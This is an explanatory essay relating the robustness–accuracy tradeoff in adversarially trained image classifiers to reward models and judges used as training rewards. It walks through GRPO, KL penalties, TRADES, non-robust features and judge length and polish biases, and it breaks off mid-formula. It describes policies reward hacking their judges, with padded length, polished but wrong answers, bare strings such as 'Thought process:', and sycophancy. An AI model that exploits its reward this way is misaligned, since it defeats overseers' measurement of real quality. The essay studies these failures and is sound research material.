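# Does the robustness–accuracy tradeoff explain why the most accurate judge is not the safest training reward?

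## Judges as training rewards, and two ways to measure them

A judge is a model that scores or accepts the outputs of another model, such as a language or image model. Some judges are reward models, which developers train on pairs of responses ranked by people. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to give a grade, verifiers that compare a response with a reference answer, or image scorers that rate a picture for its beauty or its fit to a caption. Developers use judges to evaluate finished models and also to train models, in which case the judge's score is the reward that the model is trained to increase.

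Evaluating models with a slightly wrong judge produces a slightly wrong ranking, but training a model against the same judge may produce a model whose outputs earn high scores and do the task badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Even the judge that agrees best with human labels can be a poor reward. Work on image classifiers offers one possible explanation, since networks trained to resist deliberately altered inputs often lose accuracy on ordinary ones. Whether this tradeoff explains the problem with judges depends on what "accurate" and "robust" mean for a judge, and on how training uses its scores.

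### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, an action is a whole response to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop for language models. The training program draws a prompt from a fixed collection, the policy generates one or more responses, and the judge scores each complete response with a single number. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next round samples responses from the updated policy.

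People take no part in this loop. The reward model learned beforehand from their rankings of pairs of responses, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the ground truth reward, an unknown function that encodes what people want, from the proxy reward that training maximizes. Experimenters often replace the unknown function with something they can compute, such as an answer key, which is called the gold reward. Reward hacking can then be defined as a rise in the judge's score while the gold reward stays flat or falls.

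Policy-gradient methods make the adjustment by computing an advantage for each sampled response, which measures how far its reward is above or below the typical reward for that prompt. They then change the response's probability in proportion to its advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the typical reward with an extra network and clips each update, so that the same batch stops raising the probability of a response that has already become much more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping but drops the extra network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

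Suppose, for example, that a judge accepts or rejects, with rewards of 1 and 0, and that the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem. If the judge accepts one of them, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the accepted response has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response has an advantage of only about 0.6. The single accepted response therefore gets an advantage more than four times as large, even if the judge was wrong to accept it. GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the update reinforces everything in the accepted response, including parts that had no bearing on its score.

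Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began. Many training runs therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the judge's score, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy at the start. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the current policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase the reward. Lambert notes that many developers who adapted this training for reasoning models have turned off the KL penalty.

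Best-of-n selection uses a judge without any training. The policy writes n responses, the judge scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The selected responses still follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) note that sampling 32 responses per prompt gives a KL shift close to that of PPO training. They also point out that a larger n makes the pool more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a bad answer that the judge scores above all the rest.

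### Measuring a judge on average

Judges are usually measured by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge gives the higher score to whichever of two responses to the same prompt is labeled better. Razin and colleagues write it as an expectation over a distribution of pairs, so a judge's accuracy is always relative to the pairs that somebody collected.

When responses are either correct or incorrect, two other measures are common. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the judge accepts. If the judge gives graded scores, this rate depends on the threshold for acceptance.

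The invented example below has two judges scoring the same eight responses to one problem, four good and four bad, with acceptance above 0.5.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the good responses | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.52, 0.30 |
| Scores of the bad responses | 0.95, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Good–bad pairs in the right order | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
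| AUC | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| False-positive rate | 25% | 50% |
| Response that best-of-8 selects | bad | good |

Judge A does better on every average measure, ranking more pairs correctly and accepting half as many bad responses. But its one serious error is at the very top of its scale, where best-of-8 selection picks its response. Judge B makes more mistakes, but they are all in the middle of its scale, where they don't harm best-of-8 selection. Real judges may not differ in this way, and a judge with a higher AUC will often select better responses too. The example shows only that average measures are not enough to determine which judge selects better.

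AUC and pairwise accuracy are equal in the table because it has a single prompt, no ties, and pairs that each contain one good and one bad response. They differ when an evaluator pools many prompts, because pooled AUC also compares answers to different questions and so penalizes a judge that scores some prompts more generously than others. Frick and colleagues rescale the scores within each prompt before computing AUC. Neither measure depends on the size of the gap between two scores, so judge A would rank responses just as well if all its scores were divided by 100.

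Like overall accuracy, a judge's overall false-positive rate can hide a type of bad answer that the judge often accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore defines a separate rate for each fixed string, such as the words "Thought process:", as the share of problems on which the judge accepts that string as a correct solution. A judge can accept one such string on most problems and never accept another. If both strings are rare in a test set, the judge's overall false-positive rate can still be low.

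### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Researchers studying image classifiers developed a different kind of measure in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) states two conditions for such an attack: the altered image must receive a wrong label, and the size of the alteration, by a fixed distance measure, must not exceed a limit ε. An alteration within such a limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation. For small colour photographs, a common limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%.

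Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it gives the correct label and no permitted alteration can change that. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) defines the two next to each other, and in simplified notation they read:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big]$$

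$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

In these formulas, $x$ is an image, $y$ its true label, $f$ the classifier and $\delta$ the alteration. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Both quantities are averages over the same test images, but the minimum in the second replaces each image's result with the worst result obtainable near that image. If a network classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and an attacker can find an alteration that causes an error for 60 of those 95, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 35%.

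Because the minimum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different alteration for each image after seeing it. If the attacker had to apply one alteration to every image, accuracy would be the same or higher. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contrasts ordinary training, which lowers the average loss, with adversarial training, which lowers the average of the worst loss within reach of each example.

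Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can choose to leave the image unchanged. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states this in terms of errors and adds that the two errors are equal when the limit on the attacker's changes is zero. The inequality alone does not establish a tradeoff, because it compares two accuracies of the same network and does not show whether raising robust accuracy would lower clean accuracy.

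Measuring robust accuracy is also harder. Nobody can check every permitted alteration of an image, so evaluators run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones did not. A measured robust accuracy of 35% therefore means 35% or less, whereas a clean accuracy of 95% is an estimate with ordinary sampling error.

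Text has no pixels to shift by a small amount, so *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses rankings to test a judge's robustness. An attacker takes a response labelled as rejected in the preference data and edits its characters, words or tokens. The attack succeeds if the edited version outscores the chosen response. For attacks that insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen response, any rise in score counts as a success. These tests don't require a general definition of a bad response, but they assume that the edits have not turned the rejected response into a good one. That assumption is safe for scrambled letters but less safe for fluent rewording.

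### From the test set to the training run

Developers choose a judge by its accuracy on responses that existed before training, then use it to score responses produced during training. Razin and colleagues observe that benchmarks contain ranked outputs from assorted sources, while the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Frick and colleagues add that evaluators created the errors in some benchmark pairs by altering a good response or the prompt, and that these errors do not resemble the ones a policy makes by itself.

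The judge's own scores determine which responses become common, so the new responses do not differ from the old ones at random. Under the policy that maximizes the penalized objective above, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the starting policy is bad but the judge wrongly scores it 2, while every other response scores 1. A test set of 2,000 responses from the starting policy would most likely not include the bad response. With β at 0.1, the bad response's probability grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the others, and it makes up about 69% of the optimal policy's responses. With β at 0.5, it makes up less than one in 1,000.

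Actual runs stop well short of this optimum, and they can only reinforce responses they sample. Lyu and colleagues point out that in GRPO, a flaw in the judge has no effect until the policy happens to produce a response that triggers it. The damage an error can do therefore depends on the policy and the length of the run as well as on the judge, but pairwise accuracy on a fixed set doesn't account for either the policy or the run length. Robust accuracy does measure the worst case, but only within a small neighbourhood of existing inputs, and the policy can move outside it.

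Researchers give different reasons why an accurate judge can be a poor training reward. One view, which extends the argument of Tsipras and colleagues from classifiers to judges, is that the last points of accuracy come from features that accompany quality in ordinary responses but that a policy can produce without the quality. The most accurate judge would then be exploitable because of what makes it accurate. Tamber and colleagues also treat the policy as an adversary, but they consider exploitability a defect of training that adversarial training can reduce with little or no loss of accuracy. Razin and colleagues attribute the problem to the pairing of judge and policy. They argue that even a perfectly accurate judge can be a poor reward if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses a particular policy is likely to write, because the policy then improves very slowly. A judge that suits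 one policy may therefore fail another.

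## How robustness came to cost accuracy in image classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy can conflict. This contradicted a common expectation that robustness would improve accuracy. Small changes to the pixels don't alter what a photograph shows, so a network that ignores them should be a better classifier overall. Adversarial training, which uses altered copies of the images, also gives the network more varied examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that early experiments on small datasets had found such a benefit, but that adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

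### The first measurements

Kurakin and colleagues trained their network against one-step attacks. These attacks compute which direction of change in each pixel pushes the network towards a wrong answer, then move every pixel in that direction by the maximum amount allowed. The training lowered accuracy on clean images only from 78.4% to 77.6% and raised accuracy against one-step attacks of size 8/255 from 27.2% to 74.5%.

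The small loss of accuracy was misleading, because the network had gained very little robustness. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the direction at each one. At the same limit of 8/255, the strongest iterative attack that Kurakin and colleagues tried reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 1.8% and the adversarially trained network's to 3.0%. They also trained on iterative attacks, but the network did not become robust and its clean accuracy fell significantly.

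Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, got iterative training to work on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They searched for the worst alteration of each training image using projected gradient descent (PGD), then trained the network on the altered images. PGD starts from a random point within the permitted limit and takes seven steps, pulling back any pixel that has moved too far after each one. They tested PGD's strength by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The highest losses it reached were all similar, which suggested that other attacks using the same gradient information would not find much worse alterations.

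They also tested a network trained on one-step attacks, which correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of images altered by a one-step attack, and none altered by PGD. Accuracy under a weak attack can exceed clean accuracy because the attack doesn't find the worst-case alteration. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same pattern and called it label leaking. The attack uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable alteration, and the network learns to infer the label from it.

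The table gives the original figures for ordinary training and for adversarial training with iterative attacks. Each attack has the limit shown.

| Source | Data and limit | Ordinary training: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, narrow network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.7% / 0.8% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues, wide network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.2% / 3.5% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
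| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% / 0.00% | 79.57% / 41.93% |

The ordinary networks correctly classify more than 90% of clean images but almost none under attack. Adversarial training raises accuracy on attacked images to a little under half, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 8 to 13 percentage points.

Tsipras and colleagues used a restricted version of ImageNet that groups some of the classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". Clean accuracy fell there too as they trained against stronger attacks. On the full dataset, *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had a clean accuracy of 75.80% after ordinary training and 50.99% after adversarial training with a limit of 16/255. Under attacks of that size, the ordinarily trained network scored 0.00% and the adversarially trained one scored 35.82%.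 Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of two deeper networks by 22 and 20 points, compared with 25 for the ResNet-50.

The limit in that experiment was twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the loss of accuracy depends heavily on such choices. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) lists five adversarially trained versions of the same network, with clean accuracies from 73.73% to 54.53%. The most accurate of them lost only about 2 points. The argument started from these figures, and newer networks have improved on them.

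Mądry and colleagues suggested a possible explanation for the loss of accuracy, which is that the network is too small. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the images, while a robust one has to separate a small box of permitted alterations around each image, which may take a much more complicated boundary. In their experiments, very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. If size were the whole explanation, a large enough network would lose no accuracy.

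Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added images, and on the full datasets it generally became a loss. If a shortage of data had caused the loss, more images should have reduced it. Training against larger attacks also lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, attack limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 gave clean accuracies of 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. Mixing clean images into each training batch did not remove the tradeoff. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

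### A problem in which no classifier can have both

To show that a loss of this kind need not come from the network or the training method, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem in which it is unavoidable. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

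The feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$, such as 0.95. The other $d$ features are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean of that distribution is a small number $\eta$ when the label is +1 and $-\eta$ when the label is −1.

With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the sign of one weak feature is right 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has the same mean, 0.03 times the label, and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Using $x_1$ alone gives 95% accuracy, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features.

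An attacker who may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06, can subtract $2\eta y$ from each weak feature, which moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. Their average is then centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. A shift of 0.06 is tiny compared with the natural spread of any single weak feature, and far too small to change the sign of $x_1$, which is always +1 or −1.

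A cleverer classifier might combine $x_1$ with the weak features and keep most of the benefit of both. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out. Any classifier whose clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$ or more.

The proof depends on the attack making one kind of example look exactly like another. If an example has label +1 and $x_1$ is also +1, the attack shifts the mean of its weak features to $-\eta$, as if the label were −1. The example then looks just like an unattacked one with label −1 on which $x_1$ happens to be wrong. A classifier cannot tell the two apart, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them.

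Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on clean examples where $x_1$ agrees with the label, and $b$ its error rate on clean examples where $x_1$ disagrees. Its overall clean error is $pa+(1-p)b$, which is at most $\delta$. Under attack, its accuracy is $b$ on the agreeing examples and $a$ on the disagreeing ones, so its overall accuracy is $pb+(1-p)a$. For a given clean error, this accuracy is highest when all the classifier's clean mistakes are on the disagreeing examples. Then $a=0$ and $b$ is at most $\delta/(1-p)$, which gives the bound.

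With $p$ = 0.95 and $\delta$ = 0.01, the bound is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.19. The disagreeing examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. It is then right on at most a fifth of the attacked agreeing examples, which make up the other 95%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The bound rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and falls to 1.9% at 99.9%.

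At 95% clean accuracy, the cap on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches both. The two goals conflict only over the last few points of clean accuracy, above what the robust feature can provide. But going from 95% to 99% clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

The training objective determines which classifier results. Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a support vector machine, a standard linear method, gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives a classifier that ignores the weak features and has an accuracy of $p$ on both measures. The proof assumes that $\eta \geq 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \leq 0.975$. More data would not change either result, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is in the distribution that generates the examples.

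People seem to be a counterexample to the tradeoff, since they recognize objects accurately and small pixel changes don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, and that part of this lead may come from brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on brittle features for their accuracy, and would lose some of it if training removed those features.

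### Non-robust features in real photographs

The artificial problem has weak, fragile features because its designers put them there. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs also contain such features.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary data, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has altered each image in the worst permitted way:

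$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

Here $\delta$ is an alteration of the image, as in the definition of robust accuracy, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of alterations the attacker may make. A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature. The weak features in the artificial problem are non-robust, since their correlation with the label is about $\eta$ before the attack and about $-\eta$ after it. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the average loss.

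Their main experiment tests whether adversarial alterations contain real information about the classes. For each training image, such as a photograph of a dog, they chose a random target class, such as cat. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting dataset looks like normal photographs with random labels. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered test images with correct labels.

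The new network got 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 87.9% on the restricted version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original data got 95.3% and 96.6%. If the alterations were meaningless noise that happened to fool one particular network, the new network should have done no better than chance.

In a second version, the target class depended on the true class, so that, for example, every dog was relabeled "cat". The visible content was now misleading, because a network that learned what dogs look like would call them cats on the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, so the networks had learned from the invisible alterations.

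Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network represented it in almost the same way as the training image. The new image contained roughly the information that the robust network uses, and little else that predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Fragility can therefore come from the data, even when the training method stays the same.

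The account also explains why an alteration made to fool one network often fools another. If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained separately will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

These experiments have limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from robust features that leaked into the alterations. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without using non-robust features, and a network trained on them learns nothing general, so at least some adversarial examples are flaws in a particular network. Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They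 Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart.

The relabelling experiment has another limit that matters more for the question of judges. It shows that non-robust features are enough to classify many images correctly, but not that a classifier needs them. A network could in principle reach the same accuracy using robust features alone. In the artificial problem, the weak features are necessary because $x_1$ is wrong 5% of the time and only they can correct it. For photographs, the evidence that non-robust features are necessary is mainly that adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy, and that loss could have other causes.

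### TRADES and the choice of a balance

If some loss is unavoidable, developers need a way to choose how much to accept. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* provides one, a training method called TRADES. It starts from a division of the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered but that a permitted alteration can make it get wrong. These examples lie close enough to the decision boundary, the line between one predicted class and another, for the alteration to move them across it. A network with 95% clean accuracy and 35% robust accuracy has a robust error of 65%, made up of a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of 60%.

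The division is exact, but a training program can't minimize either error directly, because both are counts of right and wrong answers that give an optimizer no direction to follow. TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's output on the image, $f(x)$, with its output on the nearby image $x'$ where the two outputs differ most. The second term does not use the true label, so it penalizes the network for changing its answer even when the original answer was wrong. In TRADES, the weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and higher values favour robustness. Standard adversarial training has no such weight because its only term is the loss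 on the altered image.

The paper varied this weight for a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255:

| Weight on the second term ($1/\lambda$) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first gains in robustness lower clean accuracy only slightly, but later gains lower it more. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increases accuracy under attack by about 11 points and reduces clean accuracy by less than 2, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases accuracy under attack by 6 points and reduces clean accuracy by more than 5. On MNIST, the same range of weights raised accuracy under attack from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

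The training method also affects how much accuracy a robust network loses. With a larger network and the weight at 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under attack. The method of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04% on the same test, so some of the accuracy that earlier networks had lost was due to how they were trained. With the weight at 6, TRADES traded clean accuracy for robustness, scoring 84.92% and 56.61%. It remains a standard baseline, although *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats the criticism that its second term ties together the outputs for an image and its altered copy even when the network misclassifies the original. Later researchers dispute whether the tradeoff is inherent.

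The TRADES paper also gives an artificial example in which a tradeoff arises without any weak features. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the true label switches every time the position increases by $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows these switches is always right on unaltered points, but an attacker who can move a point by $\varepsilon$ can always make it wrong. A classifier that gives every point the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. In this example, the attack moves a point to where the other label is true, but the robust error is still measured against the old label. The corresponding attack on a photograph would change a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. A measured tradeoff can therefore also mean that the limit on the attacker allows changes that are too large for the task.

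### What the theorem assumes

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires an attacker who can move each weak feature by at least $2\eta$. If the limit were $\eta/2$, the average of the weak features would still be one and a half standard deviations on the right side of zero, and a classifier using only that average would be right about 93% of the time under attack. If the attacker could move $x_1$ by 1, they could set it to zero for both classes, and no classifier would do better than chance. Accuracy and robustness conflict in the theorem because the limit is large enough to reverse the weak features but too small to erase the strong one.

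The weak features must also predict the label beyond the training set. In a finite training set, some features will correlate with the label by chance, and Tsipras and colleagues note that ordinary training gives weight to these too. An attacker can exploit them just as easily, but they don't improve accuracy on new data, so a classifier that ignored them would become more robust without losing accuracy.

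Even when the weak features predict the label, removing them lowers accuracy only if the robust features leave some errors for them to correct. If $x_1$ always matched the label, a classifier that used it alone would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds a fragile one, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

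## The view that accurate judges are exploitable because they use features a policy can fake

One explanation for why accurate judges make poor rewards is that they meet the conditions of Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. In ordinary data, long, well-formatted and confident answers are better than average, so a judge trained to agree with human labels learns to score them higher. A policy can then produce answers with these features that are no better.

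### From non-robust features to judge biases

The comparison with image classifiers goes as follows:

| | Image classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a photograph | a prompt and a response |
| Label | the object in the photograph | which response is better, or whether it is correct |
| Robust feature | the object's visible shape | valid reasoning, a right answer |
| Non-robust feature | a faint pattern in the pixels | length, formatting, confident tone, fluent reasoning |
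| What changes the feature | an attacker, within a fixed limit | the policy, as training changes what it writes |

A judge's bias fits this comparison only if the feature it favors predicts quality on ordinary data. Some judges accept a near-empty answer such as "Thought process:", but that error doesn't improve their accuracy, and correcting it need not reduce accuracy. The distinction between genuine and fakeable features is also less clear for text than for pixels. A longer answer may contain more useful detail or only padding, so length can both indicate quality and be used to fake it.

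Length helps a judge predict which response people chose. The longer response was chosen in 66% of the test pairs in *ODIN* (2024), which trains judges to separate length from quality. The figure was 58% in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out in *RRM* (2024) that if 80% of winning responses were longer, a judge could be 80% accurate by counting tokens. They also prove that when such a feature and real quality are perfectly correlated, preference data cannot show whether people were responding to the feature or to the quality.

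Trained judges do rely on length. The ordinary reward model in *ODIN* agreed with the human label in 86.8% of pairs where people had chosen the longer response, but in only 39.3% of pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. One of the ordinary judges trained by Zhao and colleagues, which was based on the language model Gemma, scored 80.9% and 47.6% on the same kinds of pair. The pairs where people chose the shorter response may be harder, but difficulty alone would not push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

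Judges also exaggerate the preferences they learn from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured skew, or how strongly preferences lean towards responses with more of some feature. The judges' skew was 60.1% for length and 47.5% for jargon, compared with 33.7% and 20.9% for people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests this happens because a judge has to compress many aspects of quality into one score, and length is easier to represent in a single number than a subtler quality like conciseness. The part of a bias that goes beyond human preferences does not help the judge agree with people, so removing it should reduce accuracy only slightly.

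Length is the easiest of these features to measure, but there are many others. *HARVE* (2026) assembled 1,203 matched pairs of good and "hacked" answers. Some of the hacked answers cite fake authorities, skip necessary steps in the reasoning, agree too readily with the user, or hide errors behind polished writing.

### A judge that does best by ignoring the evidence

An invented example shows how choosing a judge for its accuracy can produce one that relies entirely on a fakeable feature. Half of a policy's answers are correct. Polish, meaning neat formatting and a confident tone, appears in 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. An independent check, such as working out the result by another method, passes 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Among correct answers, polish makes passing the check no more or less likely, and the same is true among wrong answers.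 A thousand answers then divide like this:

| | Correct | Wrong | More accurate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, passes the check | 360 | 10 | accept |
| Polished, fails the check | 90 | 40 | accept |
| Unpolished, passes the check | 40 | 90 | reject |
| Unpolished, fails the check | 10 | 360 | reject |

Polish and the check can disagree in two ways, and in each, polish is right on 90 answers and the check on 40. The most accurate rule therefore accepts every polished answer and rejects the rest. It is right on 900 of the 1,000 answers and never uses the check. A rule that used only the check would be right on 800, so a developer who compared the two rules on accuracy would discard the check-only rule.

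Suppose training now teaches the policy to polish everything, while half of its answers are still wrong. The polish rule accepts all 1,000 answers and is right on 500. It also gives every answer the same reward, so every advantage in GRPO is zero and the policy learns nothing more from it. The check is still right on 800 answers, and it still gives correct answers a higher average reward than wrong ones. Using the check instead of the polish rule lowers accuracy by 10 points on the original answers and raises it by 30 points on the polished ones.

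### Why training would find the feature

The example assumes that the policy will learn to polish its answers. Gleave and McLean give a general reason to expect this in an essay on AI safety with vulnerable machine learning systems. Many proposals for making an AI system safe use a second system, which the essay calls a helper, to train or check the main one. If the helper is an overseer that gives feedback, as a reward model does, the main system is trained to raise the overseer's score. Exploiting an error that raises the score meets this objective just as well as doing good work. Training therefore works as an attack on the overseer, even if nobody intends one and the policy has no notion of one.

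Gleave and McLean rate the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations and gains nothing by fooling a judge. These ratings are estimates, not measurements. They also argue that the attacker can be much weaker than its target. Their example is the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. But that opponent's only goal was to beat a fixed program, whereas a KL penalty often constrains a policy in training. Critics also reply that the finished policy matters, not the reward model.

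Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which optimization makes a trait more common. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it does not. Moving from the starting policy to the one that maximizes the penalized objective changes the trait's frequency on a prompt by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}$$

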